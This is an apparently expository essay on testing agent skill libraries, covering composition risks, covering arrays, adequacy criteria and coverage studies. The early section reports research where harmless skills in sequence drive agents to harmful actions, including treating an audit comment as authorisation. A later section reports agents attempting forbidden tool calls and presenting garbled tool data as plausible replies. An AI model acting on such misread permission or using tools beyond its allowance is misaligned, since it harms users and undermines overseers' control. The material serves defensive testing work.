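In *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, Xie, Du and colleagues (2026) built test scenarios in which skills that seem safe alone can lead to harm when an agent uses them in sequence. They counted a trial as harmful only if it changed the state of a simulated environment. In scenarios where one skill found a target and another could act on it, the harmful result occurred in up to 33.6% of trials, but almost never with either skill alone. This kind of failure depends on what each skill can do, so testers can in principle find it using a capability list.

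Their other two kinds depend on how the agent interprets a skill's output. In trust transfer, a favourable report from one skill makes a risky later step seem legitimate. In authorisation confusion, the agent or a later skill treats a comment as permission. For example, the agent might approve a request because an audit skill noted that it "appears documented". Such context raised the rate of risky approvals from 15.7% to 27.0%. An audit skill that only reads and writes reports may not match any forbidden combination, even if its reports strongly influence the agent. Xie and colleagues designed these scenarios to expose the failures, so the rates don't show how common the failures are in ordinary use.

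Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Runaway Reaction*, likewise found that unmodified public skills could produce harmful behaviour together after passing separate security checks.

Skills can also interfere with each other when there is no security risk. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) trained a language model to perform separate operations using soft prompts, which are learned inputs that steer a model without changing its weights. Some operations that worked alone failed when combined. Swapping one version of an operation for another that worked equally well alone could also break a working combination. Soft prompts are very different from skills written as instructions, but the results suggest that a developer who rewrites a skill shouldn't assume that earlier test results for pairs that include it still hold.

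Capability lists also don't cover crowding, where an agent confuses similar skills. For example, two skills for formatting notes may have no dangerous capabilities, so no capability list will pair them, but the agent may still use one when it needs the other.

### Choosing pairs to test

Suppose all 120 skills in the invented library pass the individual checks and pairs match at the same rate as on ClawHub. The capability list then leaves 1,589 of the 7,140 pairs (22.25%) to test. At 20 runs each, those pairs need 31,780 runs, far fewer than the 142,800 needed to test every pair but still more than five times the budget.

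The list makes it unnecessary to search groups of three or more skills for this kind of failure. Each of the ten forbidden combinations is a pair of capabilities or contains a pair that is also on the list, so any larger group that matches must include a single skill or a pair of skills that already matches.

If 4.05% of all pairs were truly risky, testing those 289 would take 5,780 runs, but the developer doesn't know which pairs they are. Having two language models read every flagged pair would help narrow the list. In Wang and colleagues' audit, both models rejected 143 of the 200 flags. If the same share of the developer's flagged pairs were removed, about 450 would remain, and testing them would take roughly 9,000 runs. Both figures would probably be higher, since a pair with several flags is removed only if the models reject them all.

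The developer then has to rank what remains. Xie and colleagues define the risk of a sequence of skills as the probability that the agent follows it multiplied by the probability of harm if it does. Including how often users have both skills and how much the harm would cost gives

**expected loss = sessions with both skills × chance that the agent links them × chance of harm if it does × cost of the harm.**

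Ranking pairs of skills by severity alone can put a pair with a lower expected loss first. In an invented example, a customer-records skill and an email skill appear together in 2,000 sessions per release. The agent passes data from one to the other in 5% of those sessions, 1% of the transfers go to the wrong person, and each mistake costs $10,000, so the expected loss is $10,000 per release. A credentials skill and a web-form skill appear together in only five sessions per release. The agent passes data between them in 1% of those sessions, 1% of the transfers cause harm, and each harmful transfer costs $500,000, so the expected loss is $250 per release.

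The developer can use session logs to see which skills users install together. If only 300 of the 7,140 pairs had ever been installed in the same workspace, a 22.25% flag rate would leave about 67 pairs to test, which would take 1,340 runs. New skills have no such history, so the developer would have to guess from similar skills what they are likely to be installed with.

Testers can also use the logs to check whether data flows between two skills. Skills may share a workspace for months without the agent ever using them on the same task. To check a pair directly, a tester can put a fake customer record where the first skill will read it, then look for that record in what the second skill sends out.

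For some combinations, a rule is better than testing pairs. If 30 skills can read private files but not send data, and 40 can send data but not read files, they form 1,200 flagged pairs. Wang and colleagues suggest a rule that covers all of them, which is to require the user's confirmation when data from a file-reading skill is about to reach an unrelated skill with network access.

After the 480 crowding runs, the developer has 720 runs left, enough to test 36 pairs at 20 runs each. Some of those runs should go to pairs that the capability list would miss, such as two skills with similar descriptions, or a skill that reviews requests and another that acts on them. A few well-chosen workspaces can also cover many pairs more efficiently than a separate workspace for each pair, because a workspace of ten skills contains 45 pairs.

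## Covering many combinations with few tests

Combinatorial interaction testing takes advantage of the many pairs that a single workspace contains. The tester picks a small set of configurations in which every pair of settings, or every group of three or more, occurs at least once. Software testers have used the method for decades on programs with too many options to try every combination.

### A small covering array

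Suppose a developer can install or leave out each of four skills, A to D, which gives 2⁴ = 16 possible configurations. Five of them contain every pair of settings:

| Configuration | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | on | on | on |
| 2 | off | off | off | on |
| 3 | off | off | on | off |
| 4 | off | on | off | off |
| 5 | on | off | off | off |

A and B are both on in configuration 1 and both off in configurations 2 and 3. Only B is on in configuration 4, and only A is on in configuration 5. Every other pair of columns also contains all four combinations, so the table is a covering array. Each skill is a factor, the testers' term for anything they can set, and has two values. The array has strength two because it covers every combination of settings for any two factors. The "off" settings matter because some failures appear only when a skill is missing, for instance when an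 invoice skill has a hidden dependency on a currency skill.

Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints*, build this array with a method from Kleitman and Spencer that works for any number of on/off factors. With N configurations, it goes like this:

1. Turn every skill on in the first configuration.
2. Turn each skill on in N/2 − 1 of the other configurations, rounding N/2 down if N is odd.
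3. Never give two skills the same selection of configurations.

The first configuration has every pair on together. Two skills have different selections of the same size, so each is on somewhere without the other. Their selections together take up at most N − 2 of the N − 1 remaining configurations, so at least one configuration has both off. The method works until the distinct selections run out, which happens at

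**C(N − 1, ⌈N/2⌉) skills,**

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and ⌈N/2⌉ is N/2 rounded up. No other method can fit more skills into N configurations. Five configurations serve up to four skills, ten serve up to 126, and 14 serve up to 1,716. The number of configurations therefore grows very slowly with the size of the library.

Arrays of higher strength, or with more values per factor, are larger. According to Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the number of tests grows in proportion to

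**vᵗ log n,**

where n is the number of factors, v is the number of values each can take and t is the strength. One of their examples is a control panel with 34 switches, which has 17 billion possible settings. Covering every group of three switches takes 33 tests, and covering every group of four takes 85. Extra values cost more than extra factors. NIST's array-building tool, ACTS, needed 12 tests to cover all pairs for 20 on/off factors, but 215 when each factor had ten values.

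### Building arrays and handling constraints

Most systems mix factors with different numbers of values, and no simple formula gives the smallest array. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei describe an application that must run on three operating systems, two browsers, two network protocols, two processors and three databases. These options combine into 72 platforms, but ten tests cover every pair of values. No array could use fewer than nine tests, because the operating systems and databases alone form nine pairs.

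Tools usually build such arrays by one of two methods. AETG adds one test at a time. It generates candidate tests, keeps the one that covers the most new pairs, and repeats until every pair is covered. IPOG, which ACTS uses, adds one factor at a time. It starts with every combination of the first two factors, adds a column for the third, fills in each row to cover as many new pairs as possible, and then adds rows for any pairs still missing. It repeats this for each remaining factor. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) reports that AETG's developers covered all pairs for 20 factors with ten values each in 180 tests. Covering them all takes at least 100 tests.

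These methods are fast but don't always find the smallest array. For ten on/off factors, ACTS produced ten tests when six are enough. The extra tests also cover more combinations of three or four settings, and Kuhn, Kacker and Lei suggest that a larger array may find more failures for this reason.

Constraints make the problem harder. If two skills can't run in the same workspace, the tester must remove any configuration that contains both, which may leave several other pairs uncovered. The software that generates the array therefore has to account for the constraint while building it. Serra and colleagues point out that finding the smallest array for on/off factors is easy without constraints but NP-hard with them, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

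Adding a constraint can reduce the number of tests needed. In one example from Serra and colleagues, five factors need six tests. If the factors are skills, and skill 4 can't run without skill 5, they still need six. If skill 3 also depends on skill 5, five tests are enough, but if skill 2 does too, six are needed again. Each constraint removes a pair of settings that the tests would otherwise have to cover, but it also restricts which settings can share a test. Serra and colleagues offer an exact method and a faster approximate one that often finds the smallest set of tests. Each test is a configuration of skills, so needing one fewer is a useful saving if the developer runs several hundred test cases in each configuration.

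### How many factors a failure needs

Covering pairs is enough only if few failures need three or more factors. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo examined 329 error reports from a large NASA system for managing scientific data and counted how many conditions each failure required. They compared the results with earlier studies of medical devices, the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* adds network security software and TCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance program in which researchers had planted the faults.

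| System | One factor | Up to two | Up to three | Up to four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66% | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| NASA data system | 68% | 93% | 98% | 100% |
| Browser | 29% | 76% | 95% | 97% |
| Web server | 42% | 70% | 89% | 96% |
| Network security | 17% | 62% | 87% | 98% |
| TCAS (planted faults) | not reported | 53% | 74% | 89% |

No failure in any of the six systems needed more than six factors. Most failures involve one or two factors, and progressively fewer involve three or more, a pattern NIST calls the interaction rule. Testing all pairs could have triggered 97% of the medical device failures but only 53% of those in TCAS. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) cite other studies in which the share ranged from 50% to 97%. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* therefore recommends covering groups of four to six factors for very strong assurance, but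 notes that even this doesn't guarantee finding every defect.

Only 109 of the 342 medical device recalls gave enough detail to count the conditions. Some browser and server reports were ambiguous, and the researchers may have counted too many conditions for those. On the other hand, bug reports probably contain too few complex failures, because a failure that needs five conditions is harder to notice and explain than one that needs a single condition.

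Kuhn, Kacker and Lei suggest choosing the strength by testing pairs first, then moving up one level at a time until no new failures appear. Testers can then try one more level.

### Covering every pair in the invented library

The number of tests needed for the invented library's 7,140 pairs depends on what counts as covering a pair.

If each of the 120 skills is either on or off, ten configurations are enough to test all four on/off combinations of every pair of skills. Nine would be enough for only 56 skills. Each skill is on in five of the ten configurations, so a configuration has 60 skills on average. The library could grow by up to six skills without needing an eleventh configuration.

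These ten configurations need not add any runs. The developer already plans to attempt each test case five times with the skill installed, and can use a different one of the five configurations that include the skill each time. The matching runs without the skill would use the same configurations with only that skill removed. The total stays at 4,800 runs, and because each skill has four test cases, any given pair of skills is installed together in at least eight of them.

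However, a workspace of 60 skills is unusual and, judging by the ACES experiments, slow. Failures might also come from the sheer number of skills rather than from any particular pair.

Suppose the developer therefore limits each workspace to 20 skills and wants every pair of skills to share at least one workspace. Mathematicians call such a set of workspaces a covering design. Each skill must be paired with 119 others, and one workspace pairs it with only 19, so it must appear in at least seven workspaces. That requires 120 × 7 = 840 places, or 42 workspaces of 20. This minimum is called the Schönheim bound, and a real design may need more workspaces. A simple design divides the library into 12 groups of ten and creates a workspace for every pair of groups, for a total of 66. Dividing the library into 24 groups of five and putting four groups in each workspace can reduce the total to 48.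 Each skill then appears in eight workspaces, so the design also fits within the planned runs if the developer runs two or three of the skill's test cases in each.

But installing two skills together doesn't mean the agent will use both. An agent with 20 skills may open only one or two when asked for an invoice. Tests in the 48 workspaces can reveal that an agent confuses two descriptions, but they show little about what happens when one skill's output becomes another's input. To test that interaction, a task must need both skills.

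If each task needs five skills, each skill appears with four others at a time, so it must appear in at least 30 tasks. The same calculation gives 120 × 30 ÷ 5 = 720 tasks. The developer has 720 runs left after the crowding test, just enough to run each task once. But someone would have to write 720 tasks that each need a particular set of five skills, and many of those sets would contain skills that make no sense together. Covering only the 1,589 pairs that match a forbidden combination of capabilities would take at least 159 tasks, and probably more, because those pairs won't fit exactly into groups of five skills.

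The agent may not open all five skills, even when the task is well written. If it opens each with probability 0.9, independently of the others, it opens both members of a pair in 81% of runs. Running each of the 720 tasks once would then leave about 1,350 pairs unused. The developer should therefore count a pair as covered only when the run records show that the agent used both skills.

### Failures that appear only in some runs

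A covering array guarantees that each pair of settings occurs in a test. In most conventional programs, a pair that causes a failure does so every time it is used, unless something else prevents it. With agents, the same pair may cause a failure in only some runs, so each configuration needs repeats. If a pair fails in 30% of the runs that use it, nine runs are needed for at least a 95% chance of seeing the failure. Running each of the 720 tasks nine times would take 6,480 runs, which is more than the budget.

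The developer could instead use the 720 runs to test 36 carefully chosen pairs 20 times each. That would almost certainly reveal any of the 36 that fail 30% of the time, but it would leave the other pairs untested. Running each five-skill task once would have about a 24% chance (0.81 × 0.3) of revealing any given bad pair. Testing the 36 pairs is therefore better only if they include at least a quarter of all the bad pairs.

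Since 36 pairs are 0.5% of the total, the developer would have to choose about 50 times better than chance. Session logs could provide much of that improvement. If users had combined only 300 of the 7,140 pairs, choosing at random from those 300 would be 24 times better than choosing at random from the full list, because failures in the other pairs would not affect anyone. The developer would then have to choose only about twice as well as chance within the 300. However, the developer could also use the logs to write tasks just for those 300 pairs, which would make the broad approach more effective too.

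### The order of use

An ordinary covering array ignores the order in which an agent uses skills, but that order can affect the result. A skill that removes names from a document is no use if the agent has already emailed it, and instructions from a skill opened early may still influence how the agent follows a later one. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo warned that combinatorial testing may work less well for software that depends on sequences of events.

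*Practical Combinatorial Testing* introduces sequence-covering arrays, which are sets of tests that cover the different orders in which events can occur. Two tests cover both orders of every pair of events if one runs through all the events and the other runs through them in reverse. Covering every order of any three events takes 14 tests for ten events and 44 tests for 100 events. Ten events have 3,628,800 possible orders in total.

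In one project, testers had to start a laptop, connect five devices, open an application and run a scan. These eight steps have 40,320 possible orders, of which about 7,000 were valid and different enough to matter. The testers started with a ready-made array of 12 tests and adapted it to exclude impossible orders, such as scanning before opening the application. This gave them 19 tests, which was practical even though someone had to connect the system by hand each time.

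A tester of skills has less control over the order, because the agent usually decides which skill to open next. The tester can write requests that specify an order, such as "summarise the contract, then remove the names", and check the run records for whether the agent followed it. Running all 720 five-skill tasks in both directions would take 1,440 runs, and some tasks make sense in only one direction.

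### When one failure hides another

A test can include a faulty pair of settings and still pass. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei give the example of a short program that immediately returns a result if a and b are both on. The program has a fault that affects cases where c and d are both on, but it reaches the faulty line only if a or b is off. A test with everything on therefore passes.

Failures in agents can go unseen in the same way. If a contract-reading skill makes the agent stop and ask a question, the agent never reaches the payment step, and the test misses a fault between the payment and currency skills. The small array above is particularly vulnerable because configuration 1 is the only one with more than one skill on. If skill A disrupts that configuration, none of the six pairs gets a fair test with both skills on.

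Swapping "on" and "off" throughout one column makes the array more robust, and Serra and colleagues show that the result is still a covering array. Swapping skill D's column, for example, moves its pairs with A, B and C each to a different configuration. Larger arrays allow more such swaps, so the developer can avoid a configuration with all 120 skills on. After fixing a failure, the developer should rerun the configuration where it occurred, since the first failure may have hidden another.

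### Finding the guilty pair

A workspace of 20 skills contains 190 pairs, so testers can't immediately tell which pair caused a failure. In a program that always behaves the same way, they can rule out any combination that also appears in a passing test, as long as nothing hid its effect. For agents, a passing test is much weaker evidence, because a pair that causes failures in 30% of runs will still pass 70% of the time.

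The developer can instead search by splitting the set. Dividing the 20 skills into two halves and testing each separately may not work, because the two guilty skills could be in different halves. The following method avoids this problem:

1. Put the 20 skills in a line and test the first ten. If the failure occurs, try the first five. If not, try the first 15.
2. Keep halving the remaining range in this way until the shortest failing line is clear. Its last skill is one of the guilty pair.
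3. Keep that skill installed and search the skills before it in the same way to find its partner.

This takes at most ten workspaces, or 90 runs if each workspace needs nine. Often the developer can already identify one of the two skills because the failing test case was written for it, and then five workspaces and 45 runs are enough. The task's own skills have to stay installed throughout, because the agent will fail without them.

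The method assumes that one pair is responsible and that no other skill hides its effect. If the pair fails in 30% of runs, a workspace containing it will still pass all nine runs about 4% of the time and be wrongly cleared, so the developer should confirm the result by testing the pair on its own. If crowding caused the failure, the search will still return two skills, but a second search with the skills in a different order will probably return two others.

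Reading the run records first may make the search unnecessary. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei likewise recommend ordinary debugging over these methods whenever the source code is available. If the agent opened only three of the 20 skills, they form only three pairs to check. The other 17 may still matter, because the agent saw their descriptions, but they are less likely to be the cause if it went straight to the right skills.

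### Does the interaction rule hold for agents?

The failure data all come from conventional software. Comparable data for agents would be a few hundred real failures, each with the smallest set of skills that reproduces it. Song and Wei, Wang and colleagues, and Xie and colleagues all tested agents with several skills, but they studied crowding, flagged capabilities and specially designed scenarios. Their results don't show what share of ordinary failures takes one skill, two, or more to reproduce.

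The shares may not be the same for agents. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei suggest that failures in conventional software involve few factors because programs rarely check many conditions at once. Of 7,685 branching and looping conditions in avionics software, 74% used a single variable and 94% used at most two. By contrast, any part of a language model's context can influence what it does next, including the descriptions of skills it never opens.

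Crowding also seems not to follow the rule. In Song and Wei's experiments, the pass rate kept falling as the library grew. A few confusing skills may have caused some of that drop, but a general effect of a longer list would involve dozens of skills at once, and no small group would reproduce it. A tester doesn't need a covering array to find such an effect, since any large enough workspace should show it.

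One of the older systems, the Remote Agent Experiment, was closer to a modern agent. It was an expert system that planned operations on NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft without human intervention. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo report that tests of all pairs of input values found more than 80% of two types of bug in the system's planning software, but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interfaces.

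In *TestifAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) studied how well deep-learning classifiers cope with several changes to their input at once, such as blur, zoom and brightness. These changes often interact, so accuracy under a combination can't reliably be calculated by multiplying the accuracies under each change. If the changes were independent, a classifier that was right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time under three separate changes would be right about 50% of the time under all three. To account for interactions, the researchers trained a second model on the results of tests with one or two changes and used it to predict the results with three or four. On five image and text tasks, the estimates of overall accuracy were off by less than 7%, and the method needed 60–80% fewer runs of the classifier.

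This suggests that interactions between pairs explain much of what happens in larger groups, at least for classifiers. But the 7% is an error in average accuracy, and a developer looking for one pair of skills that leaks customer data can't rely on an average. An agent also makes many decisions where a classifier makes one, so an early mistake can change every later step. For now, covering all pairs can find some interaction failures in a skill library with a small number of tests, but it doesn't show that few remain.

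### When random selection does as well

Choosing configurations at random is much simpler than building an array, and for on/off factors it works almost as well. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei found that 12 random tests of 25 on/off factors covered 96.5% of the pairs of settings, compared with 100% for an array of the same size. With ten factors of ten values each, random tests covered only 82%. Covering the last few pairs at random takes many tests. Across their examples, random testing needed an average of 3.9 times as many tests as an array to cover every pair.

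For the invented library, the result depends heavily on how many skills each test includes.

| What the tests must do for every pair | Smallest possible design | Missed by the same number of random tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cover all four on/off settings | 10 configurations | 6% of settings |
| Install both skills, with 20 per workspace | At least 42 workspaces | 32% of pairs |
| Need both skills, with five per task | At least 720 tasks | 36% of pairs |

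If each skill is on with probability one half, a random configuration has a one in four chance of containing any given pair of settings, so ten random configurations have a 6% chance (0.75¹⁰) of missing it. A random workspace of 20 skills has only a 2.7% chance of containing a given pair of skills. Covering 99% of the pairs would take about 171 random workspaces, while a covering design covers all of them with 48. Covering designs are therefore most useful for small workspaces, which are also the most realistic.

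Gaps in coverage matter more when there are several faults to find. If random tests cover 94% of settings and the library has five independent faults, each caused by one pair of settings, the chance that the tests include all five is only about 75%.

Higher coverage doesn't always reveal more faults. *Combinatorial testing, random testing, and adaptive random testing* (2015) compared how well different methods hit the combinations that cause failures. The methods normally differed by only 10% to 30% when the strength of the array matched the number of factors involved. Adaptive random testing, which picks each new test to be as different as possible from earlier ones, could improve greatly on plain random testing, but this depended on the implementation.

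Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, examined 295,624 sets of tests for eight open-source programs. They measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely the share of value combinations a set covered was related to the number of faults it found. For random sets that varied all the options, the figure was 0.89 for the text editor sed but only 0.25 for the build tool make. Qin and colleagues conclude that coverage is a valid predictor of fault detection, although measures of how much the tests differ usually take less computation.

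Two features of the study may make coverage look better than it is. The sets ranged from 2 to 50 tests, and larger sets tend to cover more and find more faults. For the three largest programs, a test also counted as finding a fault if it contained a combination already known to trigger that fault, but an agent may use such a combination several times without failing.

Drawing workspaces at random from session logs has a different advantage, because the sample will contain each pair about as often as users' own workspaces do. A covering design includes every pair, but it may test a pair that nobody installs as often as one that appears in half of all sessions. The developer could use the covering design for the two or three runs that every skill gets in each workspace, and recorded workspaces for any runs left over.

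## Measuring what the tests have left out

Even after 6,000 runs, the developer of the invented library will have tested only a small part of what the agent can do. The run records show which skills the agent opened, which tools it called and in what order. A program can compare these records with a list of things the tests should exercise. Coverage is the share of that list that the tests exercised, and the remaining items are untested even if the pass rate is high.

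### What an adequacy criterion promises

Testers also need rules for deciding when they have tested enough. *Axiomatizing software test data adequacy* (Weyuker, 1986) calls a set of such rules an adequacy criterion. A common criterion for software is to run every line of the program at least once, and one for agents could be to open every skill at least once.

Researchers first looked for a testing criterion that could guarantee a program was correct. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997) describes two requirements for such a criterion. A criterion is reliable if all the sets of tests that satisfy it give the same verdict on a program. It is valid if, for every fault, at least one of those sets can reveal the fault. If a criterion met both requirements, passing any one of those sets would prove the program correct. But no computable criterion meets both for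 every program, so researchers turned to practical approximations.

Reliability alone is worth little. If no test set that satisfies a criterion can reveal a program's fault, the program passes them all, and the criterion still counts as reliable for that program.

Weyuker proposed axioms that any sensible criterion should satisfy. Lecture notes by Memon at the University of Maryland explain several of them:

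- For at least some programs, a set of tests smaller than every possible input must be enough.
- Adding tests to an adequate set must not make it inadequate (monotonicity).
- Having no tests at all is never adequate.

Only two of the five existing criteria that Weyuker examined satisfied all the axioms. *Analysis and refinement of software test data adequacy properties* (Parrish and Zweben, 1991) later found that several of the 11 properties then in use depended on one another, which made them questionable as a set. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) reports that no adequacy standard for agents is widely accepted, and that practitioners rely on project-specific judgements such as an acceptable failure rate.

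Using an acceptable failure rate to judge whether tests are adequate breaks the monotonicity axiom. An agent's measured failure rate might be within the limit after 200 runs and above it after 250, so extra testing would turn an adequate set of tests into an inadequate one. The developer should want to know about the higher rate, so the axiom suits checklists better than it suits estimates from samples.

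One criterion subsumes another if every set of tests that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. For example, covering every group of three settings subsumes covering every pair. But a set of tests that satisfies the stronger criterion doesn't always find more faults. Making every agent use each of its tools subsumes calling every tool once, provided that each tool belongs to at least one agent. If a payment tool fails on foreign invoices, the larger set of tests might still miss the fault because it uses only domestic invoices, while the smaller set finds it because it includes a foreign one.

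### What to count for an agent

Testers can list several kinds of item for an agent, or for a group of agents that share the work.

| Item | A run covers it when |
|---|---|
| Tool | any agent calls the tool |
| Allowed link | a particular agent calls a tool that it may use |
| Forbidden link | a particular agent faces a request that tempts it to use a tool it may not use, and the record shows how it responded |
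| Hand-off | one agent passes the task to another |
| Path | the agent follows a particular sequence of actions and tool calls |

The first four lists are finite, and a program can often extract them from an agent's code. Paths are harder to list because an agent can repeat steps or combine them in new ways, so nobody knows how many there are.

*AgentAssay* has five coverage measures, each from 0 to 1:

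| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Tools | tools called ÷ tools available |
| Paths | distinct paths seen ÷ estimated number of paths |
| States | 1 − e^(−s/λ), where s is the number of distinct states seen and λ is the number expected |
| Boundaries | extreme input values tried ÷ extreme values listed |
| Models | language models tested ÷ models supported |

Bhardwaj acknowledges that one trivial call counts as much towards tool coverage as calls with many different inputs. Boundary coverage partly makes up for this by checking for values such as zero, an empty list or a very long text. State coverage is hard to interpret because a set of tests that reaches exactly the expected number of states scores only 0.63. The tester also has to estimate this number from earlier tests.

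The overall score is the geometric mean of the five scores, so a zero on any measure makes it zero. A low score above zero is easier to overlook. An agent that scores 1 for tools, 0.7 for paths, 0.63 for states, 0.2 for boundaries and 1 for models gets 0.62 overall, even though the tests left out four-fifths of the extreme values. The five separate scores are more useful, and the list of missing values is more useful still. A program can calculate coverage from the records of existing runs, so no extra runs are needed.

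### Permissions and hand-offs in ten workflows

Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, measured coverage of agents, links and hand-offs in ten workflows built with OpenAI's software kit for agents. Their main example is an airline's customer service. A triage agent receives each request and passes it to an agent that answers common questions or to one that books seats. Either can pass the customer back, which makes four hand-offs. The question-answering agent may use a lookup tool and the booking agent may change seats, so there are two allowed links. Three agents and two tools form six possible links, and the other four are forbidden. The full list has

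3 agents + 2 allowed links + 4 forbidden links + 4 hand-offs = 13 items.

For each item to be tested, a language model writes a customer message intended to trigger it, without naming the agent or tool. The system runs the message and checks whether the item appears in the record. If it doesn't, the system gives the model the result and the model tries again, up to five attempts in total. In another workflow, the item was a hand-off from a general assistant to a Spanish-speaking one. The first three messages failed because the general assistant answered them itself, twice in Spanish. In the fourth, the customer asked for a reply in Spanish or a connection to someone who could help in Spanish, and the general assistant made the hand-off.

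| Item | Number in ten workflows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 49 | No separate result |
| Allowed links | 65 | Tests exercised 45 (69%) |
| Forbidden links | 248 | Agents attempted 23 forbidden calls (9%) |
| Hand-offs | 41 | Tests exercised 31 (76%) |
| Total | 403 | |

The paper's abstract instead reports 54 of 75 allowed links and 36 of 48 hand-offs. Those numbers would give a list of 420 items, but the abstract gives its length as 403. The individual workflow results add up to the figures in the table.

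Forbidden links make up 62% of the list because every agent–tool pair that is not allowed counts as forbidden. One workflow, with 12 agents and 12 tools, supplies 132 of the 248 forbidden links. Its agents attempted six forbidden calls, and agents in the other nine workflows attempted 17 of a possible 116, or 15%. A single percentage for the whole list would therefore mostly reflect the largest workflow.

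Tests exercised every allowed link at most one hand-off from the start in the four simplest workflows. They often missed links two hand-offs away, or where two agents had similar jobs. More than half of the 20 missed links came from one investment workflow. Many of those were hand-offs that the extraction program had wrongly listed as callable tools, so no message could have covered them.

The results for forbidden links are harder to interpret. Kahani and Bagherzadeh define a forbidden link as covered only if the record contains an explicit event, such as a refusal or an attempted call. But the results count only attempted calls, so they don't show how many of the other 225 links the tests exercised. In the airline workflow, seat-change requests tended to go to the booking agent, so the question-answering agent had little chance to misuse the seat tool.

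The count also leaves out some forbidden calls. The airline workflow scored no violations, but in a test aimed at the booking agent, the triage agent tried to use the lookup tool. That was also forbidden, but the attempt didn't count because the test had a different target.

All these results come from one run of the evaluation, using dummy tools and one small model, GPT-4.1 mini. Covering a link also doesn't show that the agent used the tool well. In one experiment, a dummy tool returned garbled data and the agent sometimes turned it into a plausible reply. The test still passed because it checked only that the agent had called the tool, had not crashed and had replied without revealing the raw error.

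### Tests of the code around the model

Much of an agent's harness is ordinary code, which developers can test with made-up model replies instead of live runs. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) examined how well the developers of ten popular open-source agents do this. They focused on code that depends on the model's output, such as code that reads a tool call or decides whether to allow it. They measured how much of this code the existing tests ran. They also used mutation testing, in which a program plants small faults and counts how many make a test fail.

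| Agent | Tests | Lines run | Planted faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code | 595 | 93% | 71% |
| Roo Code | 549 | 68% | 61% |
| OpenClaw | 2,352 | 57% | 53% |
| OpenHands | 2,646 | 55% | 42% |
| RD-Agent | 75 | 5% | 4% |
| Average of all ten | | 44% | 34% |

The number of tests is a poor guide to coverage. OpenClaw has four times as many tests as Kimi Code, but its codebase is much larger and its tests run a much smaller share of it. Xiong and colleagues attribute part of the difference to Kimi Code's reusable helpers, which make it easy to produce valid model replies and realistic sequences of events.

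They also sampled 700 decisions in the code, such as "if the tool call has no arguments". Tests had tried every outcome of 26% of these decisions, some outcomes of 25% and no outcome of 50%. Permission checks were fully tested most often (15 of 30), and decisions that coordinate an agent's work least often (14 of 98). Only nine of 51 decisions about recovering from errors were fully tested. A tester can easily imitate a permission check that returns yes or no, but has to recreate a long series of earlier events to test error recovery.

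Xiong and colleagues then built HarnessTester, which uses a language model to write tests for the code that existing tests miss. In the latest versions of the agents, it found 122 faults, 88 of them previously unknown, and developers had confirmed 69 of those. One was in Browser Use, which is supposed to remove passwords and keys from its saved history but left in any that were in a list inside another list. Live runs could easily miss this fault because the agent would complete the user's task normally.

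### Does higher coverage find more faults?

A test can't reveal a fault in code it never runs, so some link between coverage and fault detection is inevitable. The link looks very close across Xiong and colleagues' ten agents. Ranking the agents by lines run gives the same order as ranking them by planted faults caught, except that two neighbouring agents swap places. But this comparison doesn't separate the effect of coverage from that of having more or better tests.

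The number of tests alone can produce such a link, as it may have done in Qin and colleagues' study. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) cites a study by Inozemtseva and Holmes, who found that coverage was not strongly correlated with a test suite's effectiveness once they controlled for its size. Coverage may still matter, since suites of the same size often vary little in coverage, which makes a relationship hard to detect.

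A test can also trigger a fault without detecting it, if the test doesn't check the right thing. In Xiong and colleagues' study, the tests never ran the code containing about 38% of the planted faults, and ran the code containing another 26% without detecting them. The tests therefore missed roughly four in ten of the faults in code they had run.

Two studies of programs written by language models found that tests designed to meet standard coverage measures can miss faults. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs in large language models generated code?* (2026) selected tests to maximise three standard measures. These tests triggered a moderate share of the faults but detected few of them. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) had a language model write one set of tests to cover a program's code and another to cover the prompt describing what the program should do. Across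 two benchmarks, the prompt-guided tests found 59 faults that the code-guided tests missed, but missed nine that the code-guided tests found.

The code-guided tests triggered about three times as many faults as they detected. A model that writes tests from faulty code may treat the faulty behaviour as correct. A skill's instructions can mislead a test writer in the same way. If the instructions give the wrong tax rate, tests based on them will expect that rate. Even among test sets of equal size, those with higher prompt coverage tended to find more faults, so what the tests cover seems to matter.

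The best evidence for agents comes from *FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested 16 multi-agent applications. Its system covered about 91% of individual agents' behaviours and the best rival covered about 90%, yet it reported 61 failures while the three rivals reported between two and six each. The rivals detected only crashes, whereas *FLARE* also compared each run with a description of what the agents should do. It could therefore report an agent that was told to analyse property listings in Rome but used data for Milan. Only five of its 61 failures were crashes, so its advantage came almost entirely from better checks.

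Running *FLARE* with a newer model lowered coverage of individual agents' behaviours from 91% to 82% but raised the number of failures from 61 to 72. The model also generated the list of behaviours, so the two percentages may not refer to the same list. The drop is still a reason to be wary of comparing coverage scores from different tools.

*AgentAssay* doesn't settle the question either. Bhardwaj states that higher coverage goes with more faults found and cites an experiment as support. The experiment reports tokens, costs and response times but doesn't compare coverage with faults.

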